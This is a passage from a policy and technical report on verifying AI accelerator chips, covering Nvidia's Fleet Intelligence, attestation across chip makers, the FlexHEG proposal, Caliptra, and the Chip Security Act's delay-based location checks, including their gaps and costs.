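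Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. That is about 3% of the 3 million Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. The share of all Nvidia data-centre GPUs must be lower, because the company has sold many more chips since then and millions of older ones are probably still running. Fleet Intelligence covers about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips from all makers in Epoch AI's data.

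Nvidia has described running "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" in its own cloud, at least as many as Fleet Intelligence covered across its customers in November. Coverage should grow as foreign neoclouds install the agent. But the requirement doesn't extend to neoclouds based in the United States, or to Microsoft, Amazon and the other large cloud companies that own much of Nvidia's output.

### A data centre with three makers' chips

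Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia runs 10,000 accelerators in one building. It has installed the agent on every Nvidia server and wants to comply. The table shows what an auditor would learn from the inventory report, with computing power based on the chips' rated speeds.

| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 3,000 | 6,800 | Serial numbers, estimated location, result of the signed check |
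| Nvidia H100 (Hopper) | 3,000 | 3,000 | Serial numbers and estimated location, with no signed check |
| AMD MI325X | 2,400 | 3,200 | Nothing |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,600 | 1,200 | Nothing |

The auditor would see 60% of the chips and 69% of the computing power. Signed evidence would cover only the B200s, which supply 48% of the computing power. The report would look complete, because every Nvidia serial number would match Nvidia's sales records.

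The AMD and Huawei servers are missing because the agent checks for an Nvidia GPU of a supported generation and a recent Nvidia driver before it enrols a machine. An operator can override a failed check, but the agent still couldn't read an AMD or Huawei chip. At most, it might report the server's CPU, memory and disks.

An auditor could find signs of the missing chips in the building's electricity use. At full load, the Nvidia GPUs in this example draw about 5 megawatts, and the AMD and Huawei chips would add more than 3. An electricity meter for the building would record the total, but that would also include power for cooling and other equipment. The auditor would have to estimate that power before concluding that the operator had other accelerators, so a site visit would settle the question faster.

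Suppose a customer moves a training job from the B200s to the AMD chips. The inventory report stays the same, since the B200s are still in the building with the same firmware. The operator's dashboard would show the B200s becoming less busy, but not where the job had gone. Fleet Intelligence passes the program test only because it doesn't depend on what the chips compute, and it fails the maker test.

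### What AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei offer

Every large chip maker supplies telemetry, because operators need it to find faults and keep expensive chips busy. Attestation varies more between makers. Nvidia's service checks the accelerator itself, while the best-documented services from the other four check the server around it.

| Maker | Telemetry | Best-documented attestation |
|---|---|---|
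| Nvidia | DCGM and Fleet Intelligence: power, temperature, use, memory, errors | Identity and firmware of the GPU |
| AMD | AMD SMI: power, temperature, use, memory | SEV-SNP: a virtual machine on AMD's ordinary server processors |
| Google | Cloud Monitoring: how busy TPUs are and how much memory they use | Private AI Compute: the servers that handle private requests to Google's models |
| Amazon | Neuron Monitor: use of Trainium's cores and memory, errors | Nitro: the software that a rented server started with |
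| Huawei | npu-smi: power, temperature, memory, running programs | Secure software on Huawei's Kunpeng server processors |

An auditor in the Malaysian data centre could also ask for AMD's and Huawei's telemetry. The operator would have to export it from two more tools, and nobody outside the company would have signed it. AMD's SEV-SNP could prove that a virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares a physical server) started with the expected software on a genuine AMD processor, but not that eight MI325X accelerators were attached to that server.

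These services also check different things, so their results can't be combined. A pass from Nvidia means that a GPU is genuine and has approved firmware. Amazon's Nitro verifies that a rented server started with a particular software image, but doesn't report the serial numbers of the Trainium chips inside. The results would be comparable only if the makers adopted a shared security standard.

Google and Amazon design their own accelerators and run most of them in their own data centres. When a neocloud uses Nvidia chips, Nvidia's signature gives an auditor evidence with some independence from the operator, because the two are separate companies. Google's signature on a statement about TPUs in its own data centre lacks that independence, because Google is both the maker and the operator. TPUs rarely pass through resellers, though, so smugglers have fewer chances to divert them.

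The obstacle with Huawei is political. The US government could not easily rely on a key that Huawei certifies, and China's government would have the same difficulty with Nvidia's keys if it ran a similar service.

### Kill switches and backdoors

In the summer of 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration began investigating whether Nvidia's H20, a chip sold in China, had features that could track it or shut it down. Nvidia replied days later that its chips had no kill switches (ways to disable a chip remotely without its owner's consent), backdoors (hidden ways into a system) or spyware, and that governments shouldn't require them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*.

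Nvidia argued that hackers could also use a built-in means of disabling chips, and that owners could not remove it. It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. It cited the Clipper Chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s that let the government decipher calls. Nvidia said this design let malicious parties tamper with the software and damaged trust in American equipment. The Clipper Chip also failed as a monitoring tool. In 1994, the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access.

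The argument is strong against kill switches but weaker against attestation and location checks. The Clipper Chip exposed the content of calls, whereas an attestation reveals a chip's identity and firmware but not the user's data. The bill then before Congress required location verification but didn't mandate a kill switch. Security specialists cited by TRT World thought engineers could add location checks without compromising the chip or its users' confidentiality.

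Export Compliance Daily reported that some technology policy experts opposed even location tracking. They expected it to make customers worry about privacy and to lead to more intrusive controls later. The history of Fleet Intelligence partly supports them, since Nvidia went from offering the tool to requiring it in under a year. But the agent still only reads data and can't change a GPU's settings or turn it off.

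The requirement weakens one of Nvidia's arguments. In 2025, Nvidia rejected a comparison with phone-finding features, arguing that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Fleet Intelligence is still software that the operator installs, but it is no longer optional for a foreign neocloud that wants to comply with Nvidia's terms.

Publishing the agent's code is unlikely to satisfy the Chinese regulator either. The regulator's engineers can check what the agent sends, but they can't tell from its code whether the chip's firmware or silicon has the hidden functions the regulator asked about. Continued suspicion would give Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips Fleet Intelligence can't monitor.

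Without a kill switch, Nvidia has few ways to act on what it finds. Jacobs pointed out that the company could see its chips in a forbidden region but couldn't deactivate them. It could refuse to sell the operator more chips or report the operator to the US government. A neocloud that needs the next generation of Nvidia GPUs has reason to fear a refusal, but a smuggler who has already resold the chips may not.

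## A security processor for any maker's chip: the FlexHEG proposal

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) would do the monitoring on a separate processor that could work with any maker's accelerators, so it would not depend on Nvidia as Fleet Intelligence does. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set out an early version. Petrie and Aarne (2025) then worked through the engineering in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, written for ARIA, a British government research agency.

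### How the guarantee processor works

The separate chip, known as the guarantee processor, monitors an accelerator to check whether its work follows an agreed rule, such as a limit on training operations. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips. It either shows visible signs of tampering or responds by erasing keys or destroying the accelerator.

In the strongest version, all data and instructions for the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne call this arrangement an interlock. Suppose a developer multiplies the two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices from the earlier example. One way to check the work has five steps:

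1. The developer's software declares the operation: multiply A by B and store the result as C.
2. The accelerator does the multiplication.
3. The guarantee processor picks entries of C at random, reads the matching rows of A and columns of B, and recalculates those entries.
4. If the results match, it adds the operation to a log.
5. It compares the log with the rule and signs a certificate stating whether the run complied.

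Recalculating one entry takes about 8,200 operations, so checking 1,000 entries takes 0.006% of the 137 billion in the full multiplication. If a fraction f of the entries were false, the chance of finding at least one would be:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^1,000

That is more than 99.99% if 1% of the entries are false, and 63% if 0.1% are. The check needs some tolerance, because different makers' chips add the products in different orders and round them slightly differently. It also covers only the work that the developer declared, though power and timing measurements might reveal undeclared work.

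Only the certificate has to leave the machine, so an auditor doesn't see the developer's code or data. Governments could change the rules through software updates. The processor would accept an update only if enough members of a fixed group had signed it, for example three governments out of five.

### Adding up operations across makers

To count the operations in a large training run, each guarantee processor keeps a log with one entry per accelerator and attaches the log to any data it sends. The receiving processor adds any entries missing from its own log. If both logs have an entry for the same accelerator, it keeps the higher number.

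In the earlier example of a training run split between Nvidia's and AMD's chips, reports from Nvidia's chips alone missed almost half the operations. With guarantee processors on both makers' chips, log entries from AMD's chips would reach Nvidia's chips along with the training data, and the log would show all 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Separate entries prevent double counting when results pass back and forth. For a million accelerators, the log would take about 30 megabytes.

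A developer could try to stay under a limit on operations per run by splitting one run into several and loading the saved model into each new run as if it were outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the processor record a hash of all outside data and accept it only after an auditor has inspected it or a set time has passed. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month wait, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10^27. The wait would also delay honest developers who want to continue training an older model.

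In principle, this method works with chips from different makers and when the program changes. But Petrie and Aarne assume that each guarantee processor already has a count of its own accelerator's operations. They suggest taking the count from the chip's counters, its kernels or its power use, and engineers would have to interpret all three differently for each accelerator family.

### What makers could share

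| Part | Could be common to all makers | New work for each accelerator family |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | Circuit design, signing, updates | Connection to the accelerator's memory |
| Interlock | A network card that fits many servers | Access to the fast links between chips |
| Operation log | Format and list of basic operations | Translating the chip's kernels into that format |
| Rule checks | Nearly all of the software | Tolerances for rounding |
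| Secure enclosure | Seals, sensors and cameras | Shape, cooling and access for repairs |

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the best place for outside engineers to add a guarantee processor, because data-centre operators can already replace it. Amazon, for example, uses its own cards in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. But the card handles only traffic that leaves the server. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring GPUs over Nvidia's NVLink connection, but only 128 gigabytes per second over the connection that leads to the wider network. Google connects the TPUs in a pod directly, so traffic between them would bypass a network card. Monitoring these links would require help from Nvidia or Google.

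Encrypting the links, so that only approved chips can read the data, would also cost some performance. Petrie and Aarne estimated this for an H100 at about 75 operations per byte:

share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

That gives about 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for the slower connection. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce the cost.

The enclosure is also hard to share between makers. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure must let out without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. Operators also need to replace broken chips. A sealed rack of Nvidia chips could include spares, but in Google's grid layout a single failed TPU disrupts the routes around it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 workshop concluded that monitoring hardware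 must adapt to different chip designs and network layouts.

Petrie and Aarne's estimates for the individual projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years. Most of that would go into parts that makers could share, including 10 to 40 person-years for the processor and about 20 for the operation log. Tools to translate kernels would take about four person-years, though engineers would have to repeat some of that work for other accelerator families. These figures don't include the work of fitting the system into working data centres, which Petrie and Aarne identify as the main uncertainty.

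### Counters, metering blocks and a separate processor

Adapting the counters already on a chip would be the cheapest way to measure its work, but an operator can access today's counters through the firmware. A regulator could read the counters and also have the chip's maker add a maximum set by a licence.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed building thousands of small metering blocks into the silicon instead. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as directing data to one part of the chip or another. The block has an allowance that falls by one each time it performs that function, and it stops working when the allowance reaches zero. To add to the allowance, the block generates a nonce, and a regulator signs a licence that works only for that nonce.

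Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion:

extra transistors = 10,000 blocks × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ansari doubted that 40,000 transistors would leave enough room to protect against voltage glitches, which make a circuit skip a check, and against attacks that extract secrets by measuring power use. The main design stores no secret key, so glitches are the greater concern. Even if protection tripled the size of each block, the blocks would make up only 1.5% of an H100.

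Metering blocks don't provide a common measure of work, because the allowance counts uses of one small circuit. The chip's designers would have to calculate how many training operations those uses represent, and would need a new layout for each chip design.

| | Existing counters | Metering blocks | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra silicon | Little or none | About 0.5% of an H100 | Perhaps 0.5% of a Blackwell chip, if built in |
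| Development | Shortest, since the counters exist | 1–4 years to change leading designs | 1–4 years if built in |
| Deployment | Firmware update to existing chips | Another 2.7–3.9 years | Another 2.7–3.9 years if built in; 2–4 years in total if retrofitted easily |
| Use across makers | Different counters for each family | New layout for each chip | Shared processor with adapted connections |

The estimate of FlexHEG's area is roughly inferred. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's computing power.

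An older generation of chips takes 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. Adding the design time gives a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years for any change to the silicon. Ansari cited a similar estimate for on-chip metering, with 18 months to four years of development followed by four years of deployment.

If a maker started in December 2026, chips with the new hardware would therefore replace older ones at the frontier between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but built-in hardware can no longer meet that date unless a maker started years ago without announcing it.

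### Caliptra and SPDM

Chip makers already share a standard for proving a chip's identity, called Caliptra. It is an open-source root of trust, a small circuit that holds a chip's secret key, measures the firmware when the chip starts and signs the result. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded the project in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). The full version has about 1.64 million logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is less than 0.01% of the transistors in an H100.

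A companion standard, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), defines the messages that devices use to send certificates and signed measurements. An auditor could use the same software to query AMD and Nvidia accelerators if both supported SPDM. SPDM has lacked a standard way for data-centre operators to install their own identity certificates, so operators have needed a separate arrangement for each maker. Engineers from Google and AMD have written a specification to fix this, and CHIPS Alliance (2026), the industry group that runs Caliptra, expects it to become part of SPDM 1.5.

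It is less clear how many accelerators use Caliptra. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, written soon after the launch, predicted that Microsoft and Google would require it in all computing chips supplied to their data centres. By October 2025, Bryankel was reporting "broad adoption" but didn't name an accelerator with Caliptra. Axiado has built Caliptra into a chip that controls servers and has demonstrated SPDM on it. AMD advertises DICE-based identity checks for its MI350 accelerators. Caliptra also uses DICE, but a chip can use DICE without Caliptra.

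If Nvidia, Google and AMD put Caliptra in all their accelerators, Caliptra would cover 92% of the computing power that the five largest makers shipped in spring 2026. An auditor would still learn only which chips these were and what firmware they ran. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification describes its scope as "deliberately minimalistic", and it doesn't include measuring how much work a chip has done.

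Multiplying A and B shows why a common measure is difficult. It takes 137 billion operations if multiplications and additions count separately. A counter that treats each multiplication and its addition as one operation would record 69 billion. If the chip handled blocks of 16 × 16 numbers with a single instruction, an instruction counter would record about 17 million.

A standard would have to choose one of these counts and decide how to treat 4-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. It would also need a rule for repeated work, because recomputing results to save memory, as some chips did in the Shanghai experiment, adds operations without adding any training.

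### What exists at the end of 2026

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware on a four-point scale.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A product or working prototype exists | Cloud records, inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks in software, attestation with commercial hardware |
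| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Training runs that start only with several governments' approval |

Caliptra is further along than FlexHEG. CHIPS Alliance (2025) released the circuit design for version 2.1 in October 2025, and engineers are now working on 2.2. The FlexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne describe measures power use, which falls far short of checking a training run. Petrie's metering blocks exist only as a design.

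Physical protection is also behind. Caliptra's specification doesn't cover attacks that open the chip's package, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that makers of commercial accelerators generally don't claim to protect against physical attacks. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, the four devices on sale with the highest US government rating for physical security were all small security modules, which give off far less heat than an AI accelerator.

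### Rival makers and older chips

A shared standard can't monitor Huawei's chips unless Huawei adopts it. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) slides, the design is open to anyone, so Huawei could use it without paying. But Caliptra's four American founders decide major technical questions and control the trademark. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* lists Futurewei, Huawei's US research company, and VeriSilicon, a Shanghai chip designer, among the core members. Membership doesn't commit either company to putting Caliptra in an accelerator.

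Technology is probably not the main obstacle. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's accelerators, lets the accelerator protect its own memory and attest the sequence of tasks it runs. On memory protection, it goes further than Nvidia's Blackwell, which relies on the server's main processor.

Trust is harder to establish, because publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Ansari argued that even a government couldn't secretly alter thousands of finished chips one by one, but it could have a backdoor built into a whole production run. China's government would be well placed to do this with chips made in China, and the US government could press American designers to do the same.

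Petrie and Aarne offer two partial solutions. Inspectors could take apart randomly chosen chips and compare them with the published design. Each accelerator could also have three guarantee processors from different makers, perhaps one American, one Chinese and one from a third country, and accept any result two of them agreed on. Both governments would have to consent, and one compromised processor might still disrupt the accelerator. China's suspicion of hidden functions in Nvidia's H20 suggests it would agree only if American chips carried the same hardware.

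Chips already sold are a separate problem. Suppose every new accelerator had a guarantee processor from some date, and sales of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year. The share of all computing power ever sold that lacked one would be:

share without a guarantee processor = 1 ÷ 2.5^(years since that date)

This falls to 16% after two years and less than 3% after four. But even a small share is a lot of computing power. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1% of them, or 200,000, could do about 4 × 10^26 operations in a month, which is 40 times the EU's threshold. A site with 200,000 chips would be hard to hide, but 5,000 chips could reach the threshold in a month.

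Replacing network cards could bring some older chips into the scheme, including chips in countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest models. It would work best in declared clusters, where inspectors could check that the operator had installed the new cards. Someone hiding smuggled chips would have no reason to install them.

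## The Chip Security Act: locating chips by signal delay

It is simpler to find out which country a chip is in than to check what it computes, and many chips already contain the secret key needed to locate them. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require companies to be able to detect whether the advanced AI chips they export end up in China or another restricted country. One method the bill allows is timing how quickly a chip responds to a signal.

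### What the bill requires

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton leads a Senate version, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the vote came in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment made the bill more urgent.

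Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. People familiar with the talks described the changes to the bill as minimal, but congressional leaders had not yet released the final text. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

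The latest public version is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), from June. It covers chips and computers in certain US export categories if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors, network switches and all chips inside the United States. The categories don't name a maker, so the bill covers exports of AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators as well as Nvidia's.

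The Commerce Department would choose among four kinds of method and could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

| Accepted method | What it needs from the chip |
|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | A serial number that an inspector can read |
| Written confirmation from a US company, or another that Commerce trusts, that it still controls all its chips | Nothing |
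| Timing signals to a trusted server | A protected key, and software or firmware that answers |
| Any other method that Commerce finds reliable | Depends on the method |

The bill doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (limits on where a chip will work) or changes to hardware. The original version directed Commerce to study workload verification (checks on what a chip is computing), but the June text leaves this out.

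If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to propose rules by late September 2027 and issue final rules by the end of 2027. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the original 180-day deadline to a year. Stronger requirements might not follow until the end of 2030.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

The delay method relies on a landmark server, a computer whose location the regulator has verified. The server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Light travels about 300,000 km per second in empty space and about two-thirds as fast in optical fibre, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

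greatest distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per ms = 100 km × round-trip time in ms

Suppose a company declares that its chips are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the regulator has a landmark server in Singapore. If the chips were instead in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from the server, their reply would arrive at least 26 milliseconds after the server sent its request, even through a straight cable.

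| Round trip | Greatest distance from Singapore | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | No |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | Only with a perfectly straight cable |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | Yes, but it could also be in Johor |

A busy network or an indirect route could slow a reply from Johor to 40 milliseconds, so a reply that slow doesn't prove that the chip is in Shenzhen. An anonymous design document, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes that each landmark send about 20 signals and use the fastest reply, since congestion only adds time. Several landmarks narrow the area further, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance implied by each one's fastest reply.

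Signals travel faster by radio or laser through air or space than through fibre, at almost 300 km per millisecond. Over a direct link, a reply from Shenzhen could reach Singapore just over 17 milliseconds after Singapore sent the request. A cautious regulator would therefore accept only replies that arrive in well under that time.

Some designs use the typical speed of internet traffic instead of the physical limit. They measure delays between landmarks a known distance apart and use about 95% of the results to estimate how far away a chip could be for a given delay. This narrows the search area but weakens the guarantee. Suppose typical traffic covered 60 km per millisecond of round trip. The regulator would then conclude that a chip answering in 30 milliseconds was within 1,800 km of Singapore, which excludes Shenzhen. But a chip in Shenzhen might also answer in 30 milliseconds if a smuggler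 connected it to a private, uncongested cable. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report that first set out the proposal in detail, warned about this use of private fibre.

### Why a chip can look farther away but not nearer

The timing locates a chip only if that chip produced the reply. The landmark therefore sends a nonce, and the chip signs it with its built-in key. Most accelerators can't manage an internet connection themselves, so the server's ordinary processor passes the nonce to the accelerator and sends back the signature.

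An operator can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply or sending it through a proxy. To make the chip look nearer, the reply would have to travel faster than light. A proxy in Johor could contact the Singapore landmark within a millisecond or two, but it couldn't sign the nonce. It would have to forward the nonce to the chip in Shenzhen and wait at least 26 milliseconds for the signature, or 17 by radio.

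This protection fails if the key leaves the chip, because a computer in Johor with a copy of the key could sign immediately. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that Nvidia didn't design its confidential-computing system to resist advanced physical attacks, and that an attacker might extract a key with an ion beam or a laser microscope. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for every chip.

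Variation in the time a chip takes to sign also matters. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that every millisecond of slack gives an attacker about 100 km of fibre. If honest chips take between 5 and 10 milliseconds, the regulator has to allow for 10, so an operator whose chip signs in 5 could place it about 500 km farther away. A few milliseconds of slack could hide a move across the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, but not a move from Johor to Shenzhen.

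### Tests on real chips

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested signal timing on rented Nvidia GPUs. They first tried to locate a machine in Sofia using 30 landmarks. The tightest reading showed only that the machine was within 3,168 km of one landmark. The combined readings ruled out nine distant cities, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik.

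Later tests used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices, and were much more accurate. They placed a B200 within 44 km of its declared data centre using 169 devices, and a V100, a chip from 2017, within 270 km using 167. Both tests rejected all 11 false locations. The B200 result was more accurate mainly because the nearest device was less than 80 km away, compared with almost 300 km for the V100. One device in the B200 test recorded an impossibly fast reply because its registered location was wrong, so a regulator would have to check where its measuring devices really are.

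In these tests, the server, not the GPU, answered the timing signals, so the timing would work as well for a server full of AMD chips. But a server could answer from Johor while forwarding the GPU's work to Shenzhen, so a regulator would still need a signed reply from the GPU itself.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that engineers have demonstrated the method with signed replies on Nvidia's H100, using landmarks on Google's cloud. It gives no accuracy figure. The Decoder described Nvidia's own delay-based software as about as accurate as other internet-based location services.

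The design document cites research on ordinary servers in which typical errors were below 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar in the United States with 450. That precision would be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but locating chips near the border of a restricted country would require more landmarks.

Mobile networks might help there. In simulations, *5G CATS* reduced the variation in delay over a 5G connection to 2.6 milliseconds, equivalent to a distance of 260 km, and detected every attempt to relay a signal over 300 km. An attacker might still imitate the phone mast that serves as the landmark.

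### Identifying a chip without a key

A regulator could avoid depending on a stored key by identifying each chip from tiny manufacturing variations. Tee and Happel wrote a program that makes the processing units on a GPU race to update a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed changes the race, so each new seed produces a new fingerprint and the operator can't resend an old one. The regulator would record fingerprints for many secret seeds before the chip is sold.

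Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200s, with two seeds and ten runs for each. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. They haven't yet shown that fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, moves or changes temperature, or that the method can distinguish thousands of chips.

Speed is a bigger problem for location checks, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. A variation of 1%, or 29 milliseconds, would create 2,900 km of uncertainty, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. An operator who found a way to run the program 1% faster could hide the same distance. For now, fingerprints are better suited to confirming, during an inspection, that a chip is the one the company bought.

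Alpay and Alpay used a different fingerprint, based on how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of memory. It barely changed during six hours of heavy use and always distinguished two GPUs. Those GPUs were different models, so they were easier to tell apart than two B200s would be.

Neither method needs the chip maker's key, so a regulator could use fingerprints without the maker's consent. But both teams tested only Nvidia chips, so engineers would have to develop and test a program for each other accelerator family.

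### What location checks would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, was for 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total, per year. Spread over a million chips, that would be $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year, at most 0.05% of the price of a $25,000 H100. Renting existing cloud servers, as in the H100 demonstration, might cost less.

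The servers are only part of the cost. Chip makers would have to write and maintain software, operators would have to let the signals through their firewalls, and someone would have to investigate suspicious results. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the total cost as "feasible but non-trivial".

The government's costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the Bureau of Industry and Security would need the equivalent of ten more staff, costing $12 million through 2031. It also put companies' costs below a legal threshold of $214 million a year, but that estimate covered only companies that would have to provide information without needing a licence. It excluded what licensed exporters would spend on location checks, because the office doesn't count licence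 conditions as mandates.

Estimates of how long the work would take also vary. Transformer cited an IAPS estimate of as little as six months for Nvidia's chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimated about a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years. The bill's one-year deadline is therefore realistic only if Commerce lets companies that can't meet it with signal delay rely on inspections or written confirmation instead.

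### Which makers' chips could answer

Every maker's chips use the same landmark servers and distance calculation, but the key, the firmware that protects it and the software that passes on the nonce differ between accelerator families. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), location checks don't require a full FlexHEG processor, because a chip needs only a reliable way to prove its identity. A full FlexHEG processor would protect the key better, however.

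| Chips | Proof of identity | Could they take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | Built into the GPU and already in use | Yes, with added software |
| AMD MI350 | AMD advertises identity checks on the accelerator | Probably, if AMD supplies the software and vouches for the keys |
| Google TPU, Amazon Trainium | Best-documented services cover the server | The server could answer, but that wouldn't prove which accelerators are inside |
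| Huawei Ascend | A research design exists | Possible technically, but unlikely politically |

In the Malaysian data centre from the earlier example, the B200s and H100s could answer a landmark's signal. They make up 60% of the centre's chips and 69% of its computing power. The bill also covers the centre's AMD MI325Xs, which an inspector could count even if they couldn't answer. Counting them would raise the total to 84% of the chips and 92% of the computing power. Huawei's chips would remain outside the scheme because no US exporter is responsible for them.

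The bill therefore works with more makers' chips than the delay method does. Google and Amazon, which run most of their own accelerators, could confirm in writing that they still control the accelerators they have abroad. The Commerce Department would then rely on the companies' records rather than a measurement.

Moving a program from one maker's chips to another's doesn't affect location checks, because the signed reply doesn't depend on what the chip is computing. For the same reason, a chip in Johor would pass the check even if a company in China were renting it.

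### Boxed, idle and silent chips

A chip without power can't reply to a location check, whether it is in a warehouse, on a ship or waiting as a spare. This gap is serious because, according to Transformer, smugglers typically divert chips in transit. US authorities have covered part of it by hiding tracking devices in some server shipments, according to a Reuters report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). A regulator could also set a deadline for each chip's first reply after delivery. Avellar and Grunewald suggested asking owners to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice, which would work for any maker's chips, powered or not.

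Some data centres have no internet connection for security reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says on-site audits could cover these sites.

A smuggler in Shenzhen wouldn't let a chip respond to the landmark. The system would therefore produce a list of chips not confirmed to be somewhere permitted, but it would rarely show that a chip is in China. Investigators would have to find out why chips were on the list. If 1% of a million chips were unresponsive because of faults or maintenance, the list would contain 10,000 chips, as many as in a large smuggling shipment. But chips with faults or under maintenance would usually be scattered across many sites, while a missing shipment would appear as thousands of unresponsive chips sold to one buyer.

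Automatic penalties would be risky. *5G CATS* found that permanently disabling a chip after one failed check would penalize honest users even if their connections were very reliable. It proposed pausing the chip until it passes a check, but that would still interfere with the customer's work.

Companies might not have to report silent chips. The version of the bill that the House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required the final rule to include a duty to report failed checks. The June text says only that the rule "may" include one. Rehman also criticised the bill for mentioning periodic inspections without requiring surprise visits, since an operator who knows the date can prepare.

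CSET concluded that location checks would help by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, but that their shortcomings had received too little attention. It recommended combining signal timing with physical inspections. It also wanted a certified third party to run the servers, because a chip maker would have a conflict of interest in checking its own customers.

### Industry's objections

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund pointed out that Nvidia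 had also publicly called software-based location checks technically feasible. Since then, Nvidia has decided to require Fleet Intelligence at foreign neoclouds, so the objection is hard to sustain for its own recent chips. The objection is stronger for makers whose accelerators can't yet sign a reply.

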